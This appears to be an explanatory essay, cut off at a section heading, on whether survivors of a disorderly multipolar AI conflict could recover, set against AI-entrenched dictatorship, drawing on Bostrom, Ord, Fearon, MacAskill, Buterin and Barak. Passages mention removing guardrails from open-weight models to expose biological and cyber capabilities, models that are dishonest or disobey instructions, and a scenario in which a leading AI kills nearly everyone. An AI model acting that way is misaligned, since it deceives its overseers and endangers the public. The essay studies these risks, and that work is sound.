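# Could civilization recover from a disorderly conflict in a world of many AI powers?

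## What recovery means and why diffuse AI raises the question

Civilizational recovery is the return of human society, after a worldwide collapse, to roughly today's technology and social organization. Philosophers have discussed it for decades in connection with nuclear war. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also raises the question of recovery, because several rival powers may come to hold the technology at once, with no authority above them to keep the peace.

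A world is diffuse, or multipolar, when several states, companies or groups hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest. In a concentrated, or unipolar, world, one actor controls the decisive systems. A diffuse world may fall into disorderly conflict, meaning war, collapse or the spread of weapons of mass destruction that no authority can stop. The corresponding risk in a concentrated world is that the single power may become a dictatorship that nobody can remove. People who prefer to risk disorder argue that even a terrible war leaves survivors who can rebuild and choose again. Their critics reply that such a war might leave no survivors, or might leave a society with worse prospects than before. Because the two sides disagree about what happens after the disaster, discussing their disagreement requires more exact terms than "the end of the world".

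### Collapse, extinction and dictatorship

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines collapse as a large and lasting decline in the capacities, from industry to institutions, on which today's global civilization runs. That is much larger than the fall of a state. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a looser definition, under which a drastic and prolonged fall in world population is enough. A plague that killed half of humanity but left governments and power stations working would count as a collapse only under the looser definition. The stricter definition is more useful here because it concerns what survivors would have to restore, the capacity to govern, feed, power and supply society.

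| Outcome | Who survives | What follows | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setback | Most people | Institutions and industry keep working or soon return | No |
| Collapse with recovery | Enough people to rebuild | Society regains roughly today's technology and organization, perhaps after centuries | No |
| Collapse without recovery | Some people | Society never regains them | Yes, if the loss destroys most of humanity's potential |
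| Extinction | Nobody | No human future | Yes |
| Entrenched dictatorship | Possibly everyone | Technology remains, but nobody can remove the rulers | Yes, if worldwide and permanent |

The last column follows two philosophers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He distinguishes a world without humans, one without civilization, and one whose civilization is intact but terrible. Lock-in, in this sense, is a state that people can no longer change from within. An existential catastrophe is the event that causes this loss of potential.

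Both definitions require permanence, so a disaster that kills billions may fall outside them. According to the EA Forum, a collapse must be global and irreversible to count, and one that is global but reversible is only a "global catastrophe". The reasoning goes back to a 1984 thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and only extinction would lose all of that time. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on the planet throughout, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead.

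Parfit's argument depends heavily on the surviving one per cent rebuilding civilization. If they never do, the war loses most of the same future that extinction would. Bostrom expects that they would rebuild. He writes that one might expect civilization to return eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why it would not. He offers no evidence for this presumption in that passage. Ord sketched one possible explanation in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, where he imagined a catastrophe that brings down civilization and also ruins the environment, making recovery impossible.

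Entrenched dictatorship belongs with these outcomes, although it can arise without a disaster. The term means rule by one person or a small group that AI makes very hard to end, for instance because machines replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise disobey. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. In Bostrom's scheme, such a regime could count as a "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the highest attainable technology but in an irreparably bad form. It could also count as "plateauing" if it blocked further technological change.

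The same test of permanence has to apply to both tyranny and collapse. A worldwide dictatorship that falls after eighty years is recoverable in the same sense as a collapse that lasts eighty years. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. Likewise, a regime that has not yet fallen may still fall. A fair comparison is therefore between the chance that survivors never recover and the chance that a dictatorship never ends.

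Recovery also differs from course correction, which is a surviving society's ability to notice its mistakes and change direction. A society might regain electricity, aircraft and computers under rulers who tolerate no criticism, or it might fight the same war again after regaining them. Bostrom calls the second possibility "recurrent collapse", an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding. He thinks it requires an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down civilization every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. Rivalry over advanced AI is at least a candidate, since any society that regained today's technology would face it again.

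### How diffuse AI is in December 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models, as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Just behind them, dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Another, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul concludes that China has no single point of failure. A rival who wanted to shut China out of advanced AI would therefore have to stop many firms at once.

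Open-weight models spread the technology further. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot withdraw them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they lag behind proprietary models by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

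Other estimates are similar. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share more than three million public models, puts the lag at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for skill in cyberattack and defence. The UK's AI safety institute estimated four to seven months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these figures probably understate the lag somewhat because, as Raschka points out, companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

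A world in which the leaders are months ahead of everyone else is diffuse by the definition above, though it may not remain so. A three-month lead matters little while progress is steady, but could matter a great deal once AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that point soon. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per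 cent of the acceleration.

*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under one half. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a much later median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform experts in the top tenth in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Even so, its forecast should be given less weight because the panel answered months before METR's estimate appeared, and because forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that expert geopolitical forecasters and the general public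 had underestimated it most over the previous eighteen months, and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

Rapid progress would not necessarily concentrate power, because rivals can steal AI technology as well as develop their own. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

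### Three scenarios

Suppose two great powers are racing towards AI that can take over AI research, and the one behind comes to believe it will lose. It fears that its rival will soon be able to dictate terms, so it attacks the rival's data centres while its own weapons are still effective. The rival retaliates, the war turns nuclear, and cities burn on both sides. Soot from the fires rises high into the atmosphere and dims the sun. The nuclear winter that follows brings years of cold and crop failure, and hunger spreads even to countries that took no part in the fighting. Forecasts that such AI will arrive soon make this scenario more dangerous, since a government that expects the decisive moment next year has little time for diplomacy.

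Small groups could do the damage instead of states. Users can remove the guardrails that block dangerous uses of an open-weight model, and Semafor notes that this exposes the model's cyber and biological capabilities. A terrorist cell or sect that lacks expertise might use such a model to help it engineer a pathogen that spreads easily and kills often, then release it in several cities. Others might copy the method, and governments would struggle to deter attackers they could not identify. The disease would leave farms, libraries and power stations intact but kill the people who run them. However, a group would still need materials and laboratory skill to turn a model's advice into a working pathogen, and the figures on how quickly open models catch up don't cover that step.

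Power and supply systems might also fail without a nuclear or biological attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, so each fix revealed a flaw that was still open on users' machines. Attacking a browser is very different from attacking an electricity grid, so the experiment is evidence that attacks are getting cheaper but doesn't show that anyone can black out a continent. In a conflict, however, several sides could use such tools against grids, ports and payment systems while automated weapons strike substations and repair crews. Water pumps would stop, and fuel and then food would run short. Most people would be alive in the first week,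 but their survival after that would depend on whether anyone could restore supplies before the stocks ran out.

### The four conditions of a recoverable disaster

Recovery from such a disaster requires four things. People must survive in groups large enough to keep reproducing. They must rebuild, which takes food, energy, materials, knowledge and enough cooperation to use them. They must still be able to criticize their rulers, learn what went wrong and choose differently. And their next attempt at advanced AI must be no worse than the one the conflict interrupted, because a society that regains today's technology also regains the means to build the same weapons or the same dictatorship.

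Each condition depends on the ones before it, so confidence in any single one can mislead. If each had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%.

Writers disagree about whether these conditions would hold. Those who fear dictatorship more than disorder expect all four to hold often enough to make disorder the lesser danger. Some of their opponents doubt that people would survive, since a war among many AI powers might continue until no one was left to fight it. Others accept that people would survive and even rebuild, but doubt that the rebuilt world would be as free as today's or handle AI any better.

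## The case that survivors keep the chance to correct course

People who fear dictatorship more than disorder do not have to think that a war among AI powers would be bearable. They need only think it the lesser danger. As premises and a conclusion, their argument runs:

1. Wars, collapses and epidemics strike unevenly. Some places escape the worst, and people there survive.
2. Survivors who live far apart and answer to no common ruler will organize themselves in different ways.
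3. Where societies differ, people can see which arrangements fail, abandon them and copy the ones that work.
4. A worldwide entrenched dictatorship has no outside. Nobody beyond its reach can try an alternative, and the rulers can stop anyone within it from doing so.
5. Advanced AI could make such a dictatorship last for an extremely long time.

The conclusion is that a disorderly disaster leaves a better chance of correcting course than a worldwide dictatorship does, so people should accept some extra risk of disorder to avoid dictatorship.

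The five premises do not determine how much extra risk is worth taking. Someone could accept all of them and still refuse a particular gamble because it would kill too many people or carry too high a chance of extinction.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, stated the first premise in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wrote that "islands of civilization" would remain after a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst of climate change. His point was that a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would be worse than any of those disasters because it might leave no islands at all, so the passage is not a defense of disorder.

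A calculation shows why the second and third premises matter. Suppose that each society has a 20 per cent chance of finding a way to live safely with advanced AI. A single world government gets one try. If ten societies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent, and the rest can then copy it. It is optimistic to assume both independence and copying, since societies that inherit the same ideas tend to make the same mistakes, and a neighbour might conquer a successful society before others can copy it.

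Germany after 1945 is a real example of the same process. Buterin said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that the country was a significantly better place to live in 1955 than in 1930. Its division into East and West also let Germans compare two systems for forty years, after which the East gave up its own. But West Germany recovered with American aid and under the supervision of democratic occupiers. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no intact outsiders to help.

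### Why past dictatorships ended

The fifth premise goes against the historical record. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, most totalitarian regimes have survived for only a few decades. In a 2005 Econlib summary of *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the short life of these regimes was inherent or accidental. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

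Two of these three regimes softened when the ruler died, and Caplan concluded that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on how it handles succession. A totalitarian state with freer neighbours faces a dilemma: it falls dangerously behind its rivals if it shuts its future leaders off from the outside world, but if it lets them learn from abroad, they may lose faith in the system they are meant to inherit. Rivals can therefore undermine a dictatorship without attacking it. For these reasons, Caplan warned against any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and against any movement towards world government.

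In a later post on Econlib (2008), he quoted his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that guesswork went into it. The estimate is a poor guide to the coming decades because he made it long before anyone could plausibly automate an army. It also covers regimes that might still end after a millennium.

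### How AI could make a dictatorship last

Rulers usually lose power because they die, because their subjects revolt, because soldiers and officials stop obeying, or because rivals defeat them. AI could weaken each of these checks on their power.

Death matters because a ruler cannot be sure his successors will want what he wanted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, would remove this uncertainty. The philosopher William MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In their argument, a power with no military equal wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It gives that AGI command of the army and police, or trains every military and police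 machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI's parameters in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Because the working systems may drift as they learn, it periodically reloads the original to check them.

Human institutions have no equivalent of that last step. MacAskill compares it to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Caplan's succession problem would disappear, because the regime would no longer depend on a human heir. MacAskill also imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, in the 1950s. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

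Disobedience is a more immediate threat to most dictators. No ruler can personally arrest or shoot thousands of people, so he needs others to do it, and many revolutions have succeeded when those others refused. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes Buterin's worry that with robot armies "this check disappears completely". A drunk dictator could take offence at something online and have an invasion under way the same night. Buterin also worried that rulers would need fewer people to run a country. He noted that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and thought that similar tools might let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, hold down a whole country.

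Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, describes AI tax inspectors who would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. The example comes from his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*

Developers could try to train AI to refuse such orders. Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, for example, has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks relying on a model's character will fail. A model would need much autonomy to thwart a power grab, and he does not want an AI to decide when to leak state secrets. A model in a classified facility would also often lack the information it needs, because it has only what its operators give it, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to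 a neighbour. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules. Barak would rather give strong AI to oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens so they can watch the government.

Revolt depends on people finding each other and on safety in numbers. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities have learned to punish protesters despite their numbers. They let a protest take place, then use cameras and facial recognition to identify who attended and who led it. They may come to a protester's door at two in the morning, weeks or months later. More capable AI could also search private messages and identify organizers before anyone had gathered.

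MacAskill thinks a later regime might not even need to watch its subjects. He expects most future beings to be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose, and he thinks parents or rulers might one day choose the preferences of human children too. Subjects who had been loyal from the start would never rebel, and they might be content.

That leaves foreign rivals. A worldwide dictatorship has none by definition, but a power seeking to become one would first have to overtake its rivals, and Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours how a small lead could suffice. The ratios between AI powers stay fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but the leader pulls away if percentage growth rates rise with capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each power's capability increases at a rate proportional to its square, and that one power starts 10 per cent ahead. By the time the follower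 has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. A sudden breakthrough could widen the gap even faster.

A would-be dictator doesn't need to achieve all of this at once. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure another forty. Whether its rule could become permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks from one term to the next. If the rulers face a 10 per cent risk in every term, they will eventually fall, although they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten terms, which total more than 10,000 years. If they can halve the risk each term, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, their chance of never falling is about 81 per cent.

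### What Buterin, Barak and other advocates of diffusion defend

Most of the writers who supply these premises do not draw the conclusion. They want power spread out, and they also want to make disorder less likely and less deadly.

Buterin's fullest statement is his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, the leading AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the reply with his own comments. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences don't improve. If others had AI nearly as good, an attack might partly fail, and that prospect might deter the attacker. He infers that a single dominant power is itself a risk, and that it becomes important to spread technology to keep a balance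 of power.

*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. Buterin would use it to "armor the sheep" by making potential victims harder to hurt. The alternative is to hunt down every attacker, which people usually assume requires a dominant power that watches everyone. Buterin still favours slowing down superintelligence, and he does not think faster progress at the frontier is good merely because it is open source.

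Kokotajlo agreed that building one AI hegemon is not the only way forward, and that hostility to open source becomes riskier. He was less sure about the sheep, pointing out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour. He also feared that defenders could not make up a six-month lead. He said he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an explosion in AI capability, as long as at least one had trustworthy AI. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, replied that six months might matter less because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

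Buterin himself doubts that the balance would hold. He told 80,000 Hours that, by any ordinary political theory, many AIs under many owners are healthier than one central AI. But he thought this arrangement could easily be very unstable with superintelligence, as his point about growth suggests.

Barak sees a trade-off between control and distribution, and thinks neither extreme is likely to end well. He would not call a future good if a small unelected group or an AI controlled humanity, even if everyone were materially well off. He therefore distrusts measures that reduce competition between AI companies or reserve the best models for a select few, though he accepts narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, his other essay of July 2026, he writes that no party, including the AI itself, should have "a monopoly on intelligence". He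 compares attempts to reach a decentralized future through central control to bloody revolutions, which often produce authoritarian regimes.

Yet Barak's best guess is that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the result will be disorder. He calls this the "hot mess", an accumulation of smaller failures with no single cause. In his scenario, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack. The US government panics and withdraws new models from general use. China starts a secret programme of its own, each side fears the other, and one of them, believing it has a brief advantage, strikes first. Barak presents this as something to prevent. His scenario also makes it harder to treat concentration and disorder as simple alternatives, because each government's attempt to control AI at home makes war between them more likely.

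The LessWrong post *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, by a writer from the Foresight Institute, argues that concentrating power to prevent a war could start one by provoking rivals into a pre-emptive attack. The post also lists permanent bad values, corruption at the top and single points of failure among the dangers of one central power. Its historical argument is weaker. It associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide, but no government has ever ruled the whole world, so the examples must come from states that had rivals. The dangers it lists for a multipolar world include civilization-threatening attacks by many actors and continual attempts at takeover. The post concludes only that a multipolar world may well be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

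### Whether an AI dictatorship could still end

If a dictatorship is easier to reverse than the fifth premise suggests, people have less reason to risk disorder to avoid it. The economist Robin Hanson argues roughly this in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He doubts that any power could keep its values stable and also impose them everywhere forever. Only one of the routes MacAskill offers seems to him remotely capable of this. It is "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and Hanson is sceptical of it. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, but this is little comfort because the Earth may not stay habitable for much longer than that. His doubt about foom is a stronger argument. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, but this does not show that one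 project would leave all the others behind.

In the forum thread *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant says that most historians and conventional political science would regard the idea as "really out there". Their scepticism is good evidence about regimes that depend on human soldiers, officials and heirs, but much weaker evidence about a regime that has replaced them with AI.

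A better reason for doubt is that this method of lock-in depends on reliable AI. The ruler must be able to give a machine a precise goal and know that the machine has adopted it. Barak notes that current models can still be dishonest and disobey instructions. A dictator who built an enforcement system on such models might lose control of it. But this would not necessarily give anyone else a chance to correct course, because people could end up ruled by an AI with goals that nobody chose.

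A dictator might also give up some power voluntarily, as Forethought's essay acknowledges. MacAskill explains that lock-in, as Finnveden and his co-authors define it, is a sharp fall in uncertainty about how things will turn out, so the rulers may still be able to change course but never want to. He thinks a dictator would be less likely to reflect seriously on his values, because nobody could press opposing arguments on him. He also suspects that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Some would no doubt mellow, but it would be rash to count on that when everyone else's future depended on one person.

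A takeover is probably easiest to reverse early. Until machines have replaced the engineers, soldiers and officials the regime needs, those people can refuse to help. A takeover that leaves several foreign powers standing is also easier to undo than one that has absorbed them. The argument is therefore strongest for a worldwide regime with reliable AI, and much weaker for an ordinary dictator who has bought some drones and cameras.

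### Whether survivors could steer

The other objection, to the third premise, is that many people may survive a war and try many different things without anyone being able to direct the result. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes "multipolar traps", in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The survivors of an AI war might all agree that another arms race would be ruinous, yet each might rearm for fear that its neighbours were doing so. Agreement would be harder to reach if more states survived.

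Buterin, who wants decentralization to work, has seen a small version of the problem. In the essay that Nielsen annotates, he recalls advising Gitcoin, a scheme in which many small donors decide how to share out money among projects. Donors could reward projects they thought useful but could not mark one as harmful, so he proposed letting them also pay to reduce a project's share. Lots of people hated the idea, and he concluded that it is socially very hard to deal with harms to others through decentralized institutions.

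Nielsen thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and cites asbestos and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments phased out CFCs by treaty, without a world government. But they had working institutions, time to study the damage, and substitutes for industry to switch to. It is much harder to give up a weapon that an enemy may be keeping.

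This weakens the earlier figure of 89 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of ten societies finds a good arrangement. The figure doesn't account for what happens to that society afterwards. If living safely with AI means doing without some weapons, more heavily armed neighbours might conquer it, and the arrangement best suited to war would spread.

Technology that favours defence would help survivors keep the chance to correct course. Buterin hopes for a world in which free societies are as hard to invade as Switzerland, so that they can go their own way. But MacAskill points out that defence could become too strong. If nobody can conquer anybody, each power may keep its initial share of territory and resources indefinitely, and conquest would no longer bring down bad regimes. Each country could also use AI to lock in its own rulers, leaving the survivors of a war under twenty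 permanent dictatorships instead of one. Caplan's dilemma would be much weaker as well, because a dictatorship that cannot be invaded could fall behind its rivals at little risk, and so could shut its future leaders off from them.

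## The case that disorder would not stay short of extinction

Anyone who would rather risk a disorderly war than a worldwide dictatorship is assuming that the war would end while enough people were still alive to recover. Critics see nothing in a world of many AI powers that would make it end in time. No authority could impose a ceasefire, and each side would have reason to use its worst weapons before losing them. Even if the war ended early, the same rivalries could start another. If each war carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

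### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck. Once humanity draws a ball, it cannot put it back.

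Nick Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's world, the secret would get out even if governments closed every physics department. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

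The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
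- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A diffuse AI world has the second feature by definition. It probably has the other two, although AI surveillance could weaken the first.

| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | A possible form with advanced AI |
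|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A freely available model helps a few people make a pathogen |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain by using a destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A state attacks its rival's data centres before the rival's AI becomes decisive |
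| Type 2b | Many people each gain from an action that does slight harm | Much worse global warming | Firms each hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Developers release an AI that they wrongly believe is safe |

Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Screening could help while a technology still needs specialists, which he thinks could be the case for several years. For dangers that come from AI models themselves, that period may be much shorter, because open-weight models follow the frontier closely.

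The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because it is about devastation, not extinction. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for more than a decade. Someone who expects survivors to rebuild could accept the hypothesis and still prefer disorder to dictatorship. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not defend it. He treats even the weaker version as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

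He does give one reason to fear something worse. If a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill might be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Taken literally, this means a chance of about one in five that the person could kill everyone. But he has no data behind these odds, which express ignorance about how destructive the technology would be.

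Escalation also has a limit in the glass-and-battery world. In the more pessimistic version of the story, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until so little remains that nobody can put a bomb together. The war ends with some people still alive. They still know how to make a bomb, however, so the danger returns once they can make sheet glass and generate electricity again. The example is therefore better evidence for repeated collapse than for extinction in a single war. The limit would also not apply to any weapon that spreads without industry, such as a contagious pathogen.

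Civilization might collapse even without a "black ball", a single technology that destroys it by default. *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, by Manheim, argues that harmless technologies can make a society fragile as they come to depend on one another. If a society needs 100 systems, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 63 per cent. Real societies have backups, and Manheim acknowledges that engineers have deliberately made computer networks resilient. But he worries that engineers plan for the failures they expect. A war among AI powers would cause many failures they did not expect.

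Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands could produce the lock-in that the other side fears. He does not say whether these dangers are greater than the ones he wants to prevent. His argument is a reason to accept more central control, but it has to be weighed against the risk that the control becomes permanent.

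### Why rational rivals might fight

Most disputes between states do not end in war, because war destroys part of what the two sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states that can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If their chances of winning are even, fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any division that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon finds three possible reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one.

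One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to hide them or bluff. If both were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could give both that much. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and revealing their war plans would have made winning harder.

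AI would probably make such mistakes more common. Companies and governments may keep their best models secret, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a model's test scores. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that a state might also be unable to demonstrate a new weapon without giving its rivals a chance to learn from it and respond.

A second cause is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one will later have reason to break it. A fast AI race could create a severe commitment problem. Suppose two powers compete for influence worth 100 points a year over the next ten years. They are equally strong today, and each would lose 200 points by fighting. War now is therefore worth 300 points to each (half of 1,000, minus 200). If they agreed to divide the influence 60 to 40 every year, the power that leads in AI would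 get 600 points and its rival 400, so both should prefer the deal to war.

Now suppose that the leader will have decisive AI in a year, and that this will raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 95 per cent. After that, the rival would lose more by fighting than it could hope to win, so the leader could take everything. Before then, the most the leader can offer is all of the first year's 100 points. The rival would get 100 points from peace or 300 from war, so it attacks. Both know that the 60–40 deal would leave them better off, but nobody can make the leader honour it after the first year.

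In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power in this way. Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Sudden changes in power are the most dangerous. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over sources of power. Advanced chips are probably one such source, since a state that gained more of them in a compromise could use the AI it trained on them to demand further concessions.

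The advantage of striking first can create a commitment problem even if neither side is growing. Suppose, in the $100 example, that whichever side attacks first has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is worth $60, and no division of $100 can give both sides that much. But Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer. That history is less reassuring in an AI race, where the weapons might be only a few months old.

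Fearon takes his third cause of war, an indivisible stake, less seriously. Rivals can usually add money or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did for construction contracts. Control of one decisive AI system might seem impossible to share, and *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that states might also clash over whether anyone should build powerful AI at all. Powell thinks such cases are really commitment problems, because there is still some deal that both sides prefer to war, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Two powers might both prefer tossing a coin for control of the system to fighting over it, but the loser would then have a strong reason to attack before the winner could use it.

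*AI takeoff and nuclear war* distinguishes two ways peace could fail. There might be no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping, or there might be one that leaders fail to find in time because it is unfamiliar and they misunderstand their position. The second danger is probably easier to reduce. The essay recommends early agreements to share the power that AI brings, and AI systems that could inspect arms or enforce treaties once both sides trusted them. It predicts that the risk of war will rise before such systems are ready.

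The essay predicts that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and most technological progress intact, but that the surviving powers would be more fearful, more hostile and more inclined to rush for powerful AI. This supports the critics' claim that the causes of war would persist, but not the claim that the first war would kill everyone.

### What keeps a war limited

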